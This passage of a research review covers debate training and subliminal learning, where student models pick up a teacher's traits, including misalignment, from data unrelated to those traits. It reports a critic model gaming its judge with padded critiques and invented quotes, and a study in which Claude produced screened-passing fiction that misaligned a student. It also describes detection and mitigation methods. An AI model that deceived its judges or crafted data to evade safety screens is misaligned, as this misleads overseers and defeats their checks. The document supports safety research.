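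The critic learned to exploit the judge too. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favored disagreement, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this unless something restrains the players. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver's accuracy also rose while the critic won with spurious objections.

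A limit of 50 to 150 words per critique kept the game balanced. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the critic began to invent quotes from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. The word limit stops the critic from overwhelming the judge with text, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake, a drawback similar to the legibility tax.

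## Can a teacher pass on traits that its rationales never mention?

Judges and gates look for faults in the text of an explanation, but a teacher can have a trait that never appears in its text, such as a fondness for owls. Its solution to the problem about Jesse's carpet multiplies 11 by 15 and subtracts 16 without mentioning owls, yet a student that trains on many such solutions may come to prefer owls too. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. They call it subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection to the trait.

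### Traits in numbers and reasoning traces

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a teacher a trait, either through a system prompt (a standing instruction such as "You love cats") or by fine-tuning it.
2. The teacher does an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982.
3. A program discards outputs that mention the trait or have the wrong format.
4. A student that starts from the same base model as the teacher trains on the rest.

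The student may then name the teacher's favorite animal as its own. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student that answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after training only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the 7-billion-parameter open model Qwen2.5, they found it for only some of the animals they tested.

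Traits also passed through code and reasoning traces. Students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning traces from a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gave harmful or deceptive answers.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho et al., 2026) measured transfer through reasoning traces in more detail. Teacher models that had a strong preference for a particular animal wrote step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems. The researchers removed solutions with wrong answers and any that mentioned the animal, so the training data would pass the usual filter for rationales. They measured the probability that the student would begin its reply with the animal's name when asked for its favorite animal. The table shows the average change in this probability, in percentage points, across several animals and all of training.

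| Student | Numbers | Reasoning traces | Traces from a teacher with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +3.4 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +9.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.2 | +13.3 | 0.0 |

Gemma accounts for most of the effect of reasoning traces. The other four students gained about a point or less, and for the two larger Qwen models the margin of error includes zero. The model with the strongest transfer through numbers had the weakest transfer through traces, so a test on one kind of data is weak evidence about another.

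A misaligned teacher can have a much larger effect. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters to give harmful answers about medicine or sports. These teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions on those subjects. A fresh copy of the original model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of the questions before training on the teachers' answers to competition mathematics problems, and 25.6% afterward.

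Students show a teacher's trait more often when they train on more of its data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on unrelated data from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. Students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. When asked how to make a quick buck, the control suggested selling unused items, while the student trained on 40,000 examples suggested online scams.

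With few examples, the student may learn only roughly what the teacher favors. A teacher that favored tigers could produce a student that favored lions. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's animal stood out from all the others in 2 of 16 cases, and with 40,000 it did in 14. A developer who tests a student trained on a small sample of the data could therefore miss a trait that appears after training on all of it. Useful abilities can also pass through unrelated data. Students trained only on numbers from a teacher fine-tuned on GSM8K math problems got better at mathematics.

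### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that this is partly a general property of imitation. Let θ₀ be the weights that the teacher and student both start from, and let f(θ) be the list of outputs that a model with weights θ gives on the unrelated data. Acquiring the trait has changed the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student starts at θ₀ and minimizes the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's:

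$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f(\theta)-f(\theta_0+\Delta_T)\right\|^2$$

If the teacher's change is small, its outputs are approximately f(θ₀) + JΔ_T. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. At the student's starting point, the gradient of the loss is then −JᵀJΔ_T. One training step of size η moves the student against the gradient:

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\left\|J\Delta_T\right\|^2\ge 0$$

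The inner product on the right measures whether the two changes point the same way. It equals η times a squared length, so it can't be negative. Whatever the data is about, the student moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change or, at worst, perpendicular to it.

The trait itself follows if the teacher acquired it in one small training step on some loss L_trait, so that Δ_T = −η_T∇L_trait. The student's step then changes that same loss by approximately

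$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{trait}}\cdot\Delta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\left\|J\Delta_T\right\|^2\le 0$$

So the student gets no worse, and usually gets better, at the task that gave the teacher its trait, even though the student never trains on that task. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for image classifiers.

In a toy example, a teacher and a student each have two weights, a and b, that start at 0. Each model's output on number problems is a + b, and its fondness for owls is 2a. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 1, so its fondness rises to 2 and its number output rises to 1. The student is then trained only on the teacher's number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so a step of size 0.1 raises each of the student's weights by 0.1, and its fondness for owls becomes 0.2. If training continues until the student's number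 output matches the teacher's, both of its weights end at 0.5 and its fondness is 1, half the teacher's.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) discusses the proof's limits. The proof covers only the student's first step. Later steps start from different weights, where J is different, and if the teacher has changed a lot, the approximation fails even at the first step. In the paper's small networks, students learned more as the teacher's change grew, but beyond a certain point they learned less.

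The inner product can also be zero. If the number output in the example were b alone, the teacher's change to a would not affect it, and the student would learn nothing. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to recognize digits correctly but to confuse trousers with sandals. Students that matched only the digit outputs of small convolutional teachers learned essentially none of this confusion.

For learning from a stronger model, the proof's most important condition is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. A student with 1.5 billion parameters can't start from the same weights as a teacher with 7 billion, so the proof doesn't apply to most distillation from a large model into a small one. It applies better when the teacher and student come from the same checkpoint, as with JustRL and the 1.5-billion-parameter model it was trained from.

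Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts beyond the first training step. Their teacher network learned to classify handwritten digits and had three spare outputs that this training did not use. The student learned to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise. The student then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

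On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed, very slightly, in a direction that helped with digits. The cosine similarity between the update and that direction averaged 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each update, the student matched the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, which showed that the component had produced all of the transfer.

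### What the student picks up

Researchers disagree about how language models pass on a trait and how general the effect is. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced the transfer to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers owls might continue a sequence with 314 where one that prefers cats would write 982. At most positions both teachers would write the same token, so those tokens can't be used to tell which animal a teacher prefers.

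*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes what the student learns from such differences. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. Blank and colleagues computed one by measuring how the system prompt shifted the teacher's activations on average, and found that training shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding this vector to a teacher with no system prompt made its data pass on the trait. Removing it from a teacher that still had the prompt stopped nearly all of the transfer.

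The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer to Qwen, and adding the vectors for these animals directly to Qwen did not change its preferences. This account is compatible with the one based on divergence tokens, which show where the signal is in the text but not what the student does with it.

The role of the training method is also disputed. Most of these experiments use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and call it an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training, but consider the low-rank constraint part of the mechanism. The optimizer mattered too. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweighed the weak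 signal from the steering vector, while the widely used Adam optimizer scaled those gradients down.

Two results suggest that "artifact" is too strong. Transfer occurred in the digit network, where all of the weights were trained without LoRA. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the matrix that converts tokens into numbers, and got transfer in language models that had previously shown none. The information was in the data, and whether the student learned it depended on how it was trained. Still, results from LoRA may overstate the risk for developers who train all of a model's weights. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from LoRA or from training all the weights.

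### Other base models, other prompts and later generations

Transfer between different base models is usually weak. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) exchanged number sequences between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The Qwen student gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time with data from a malicious Qwen teacher, but at most 0.4% of the time with data from a malicious Llama or Gemma teacher. Poor selection of data doesn't explain the difference, because for each pairing they had picked the 10,000 sequences in which the student itself showed the strongest sign of recognizing the trait.

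Blank and colleagues attribute this to each model representing a trait in its own way. In their account, a model's vector for loving owls also affects the numbers it writes, but those effects have little connection to the trait in another model. However, Hu, Koyejo and Potts cite work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Rationales are written in ordinary language, which different models process more similarly than random numbers, so experiments with numbers may make changing the base model look safer than it is.

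Even within one model, the trait may appear only under certain conditions. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built three chains of models, each starting with a teacher fine-tuned to express a love of owls. The teacher wrote number sequences, a fresh copy of the base model trained on them, and that student wrote the sequences for the next copy. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

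These models had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues left the system prompt empty, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. Adding that shift to the original base model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even with an empty system prompt. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from training could therefore wrongly suggest that a trait is gone.

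The rate of decay applies only to these chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their outputs passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers whose training differed only in the random seed. A teacher whose outputs rarely pass gives its student few examples to learn from.

### Does the teacher or the text decide what transfers?

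In ordinary fine-tuning, the teacher writes the text, so the teacher's influence is hard to separate from the text's. Askin and colleagues separated them in May 2026 by having one model write the responses while another supplied the probabilities that the student had to match. One of the two models was misaligned when tutoring people about medicine, and the other when summarizing texts about sports. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. The last column covers four kinds of question, including the two shown.

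| Source of probabilities | Source of text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2 | 25.8 | 52.8 |
| Medical tutor | Sports summarizer | 61.5 | 26.5 | 51.7 |
| Sports summarizer | Medical tutor | 5.0 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Sports summarizer | Sports summarizer | 8.5 | 24.5 | 16.4 |

Changing the source of the text made little difference, but changing the source of the probabilities altered the whole pattern. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of transfer and the data determines the amount. The teacher's role is less surprising than it sounds, because the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on text has no teacher separate from the source of that text.

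Some transfer can occur even when the data is entirely harmless. A Llama student gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time after learning to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on mathematics reference answers that the teacher had no part in writing. The rate was 28.0% with the teacher's own mathematics answers. It was much higher, 57.6%, after ordinary fine-tuning on responses to general prompts, even though a filter had removed the responses that looked misaligned.

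With on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text, the rate on general prompts was 67.2%. In a related test, Askin and colleagues deleted the student's misaligned responses before it could train on them, and this did not reduce the transfer. A reader of the training text would have found nothing wrong with it, because the misalignment came through the teacher's scores.

An aligned teacher can reverse misalignment in the same way. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher on general prompts. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text, matching its probabilities and on-policy distillation all brought the students close to the original model's level of alignment. Matching an aligned teacher's probabilities worked even on the harmful text that had been used to misalign models. The students took on alignment more completely than they had taken on misalignment,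 perhaps because their original safety training made it easy to return to their earlier behavior.

### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

In July 2026, the company CTGT published a case in which a teacher's trait did not transfer. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids politically sensitive topics or softens its answers about them. The student got better at finance, and they then checked whether it had also become more censored.

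They paired each question about China with a similar one about another country. For example, they asked about the famine during the Great Leap Forward and about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. DeepSeek attributed the first mainly to weather and poor management and gave no death toll. For the second, it named Stalin and forced collectivization and gave a death toll of three to five million. Four models from American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The gap is the score for the answer about China minus the score for its counterpart, averaged over 76 political pairs.

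| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | +45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | +0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b taught by DeepSeek | −1.39 |

The student was no more censored than before. Another 76 pairs on economic events, such as bank failures, did not change the conclusion.

CTGT has a commercial interest in this result, since it offers its own financial models and advertises their accuracy and low cost in the same article. The comparison with matched questions is still a good design, and CTGT has released the questions, evaluation code and models, so others can check the result.

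The finding also fits the rest of the evidence. DeepSeek and gpt-oss have different base models, and the training data covered one narrow subject, both of which make transfer less likely. A student built on DeepSeek's own base model, or trained on DeepSeek's answers to broad questions, might give a different result. A developer who wants only financial skill may be able to avoid the risk more simply by training a model on corrected versions of its own reasoning. A version of gpt-oss trained this way did as well in finance as the one that learned from DeepSeek.

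### Harmful data that looks harmless

None of these teachers had chosen its data to affect the student. A misleading teacher could do so, and screening may not stop it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude to produce training data that would pass a safety screen but make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude try repeatedly against the screen, and it eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

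A story can influence the student through its meaning, whereas a list of numbers affects it only through statistical traces, so this is not quite subliminal learning. Stories may be more dangerous for a weaker student, because their influence presumably doesn't depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. The attacker also had repeated access to the screen, an advantage similar to that of a teacher that can try its arguments on the student first.

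### Detecting a hidden trait

A model can help find a subliminal trait that reading the data won't reveal. SALVE, a method by Hu, Koyejo and Potts, looks for the system prompt that makes the training data most probable. In theory, no prompt can fit the data better on average than the one that generated it. SALVE first finds a list of numbers that works as a prompt, then asks the model to put that list into words, and keeps the wording that best predicts the data.

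SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The best competing method succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, and seven others succeeded in none. SALVE also worked on some data that had not changed the student, so it can reveal a trait that a different training method might pass on. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector, which may have no exact equivalent in words.

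Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, has the suspected teacher write data for several different tasks and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. The trait should change every copy in about the same way, while the skills that the copies learn should vary with the task. Let Δ̄ be the average change in the weights and S the covariance matrix, which describes how the changes vary between copies. The estimated direction of the trait is

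$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\left\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\right\|}$$

Suppose three copies are trained, one each on code, conversation and mathematics. They change by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 7, 1 and 7 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill. The two changes don't vary together, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance, which is about 0.0067 for the trait and 8 for the skill. The results are about 150 for the trait and 0.6 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

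Egan and colleagues used this method to recover animal preferences in Qwen without knowing beforehand what they were. Exaggerating the estimated direction made the model bring up the preferred animal in unrelated conversations, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. But the formula returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone has to exaggerate the direction and see what changes to find out whether it reflects one. The method could also miss a trait that varies between tasks or that the tasks actually need.

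### Limiting transfer during training

Yanagisawa and colleagues' defense, liminal training, doesn't require any knowledge of the trait. It adds a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda(t)\,T^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta\right)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the teacher's text, and T is a temperature of 2. The weight λ(t) stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. Kopiczko and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect a student's other abilities, but they applied it to saved answers from outside the task, while liminal training applies it to the teacher's own text. The penalty is strongest at the start because penalties added late in training were less effective.

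With reasoning traces, liminal training reduced the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 to 0.85 percentage points. Gemma's rise shrank from 13.3 to 4.1 points. The average gain on GSM8K barely changed, from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although Llama's gain shrank by 7.3 points. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers were less consistent.

Liminal training had a much smaller effect in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, where it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. It slowed the transfer early on, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. The method may therefore delay a trait more than it blocks it, and a longer run could show how much of the effect is delay.

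A more precise defense is possible when developers know which trait to look for. Liu, Dong and colleagues regularly measure how far the student has moved towards the trait during training, and apply a penalty only when this measurement leaves a narrow range. This reduced malicious answers in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4%, with no loss of accuracy on the training task. A general penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities achieved a similar reduction but lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The targeted penalty also reduced Qwen's preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%. In the animal experiments, it lowered Llama's accuracy by about 4 points, even though preferences for four of the five animals had barely transferred to Llama without it.
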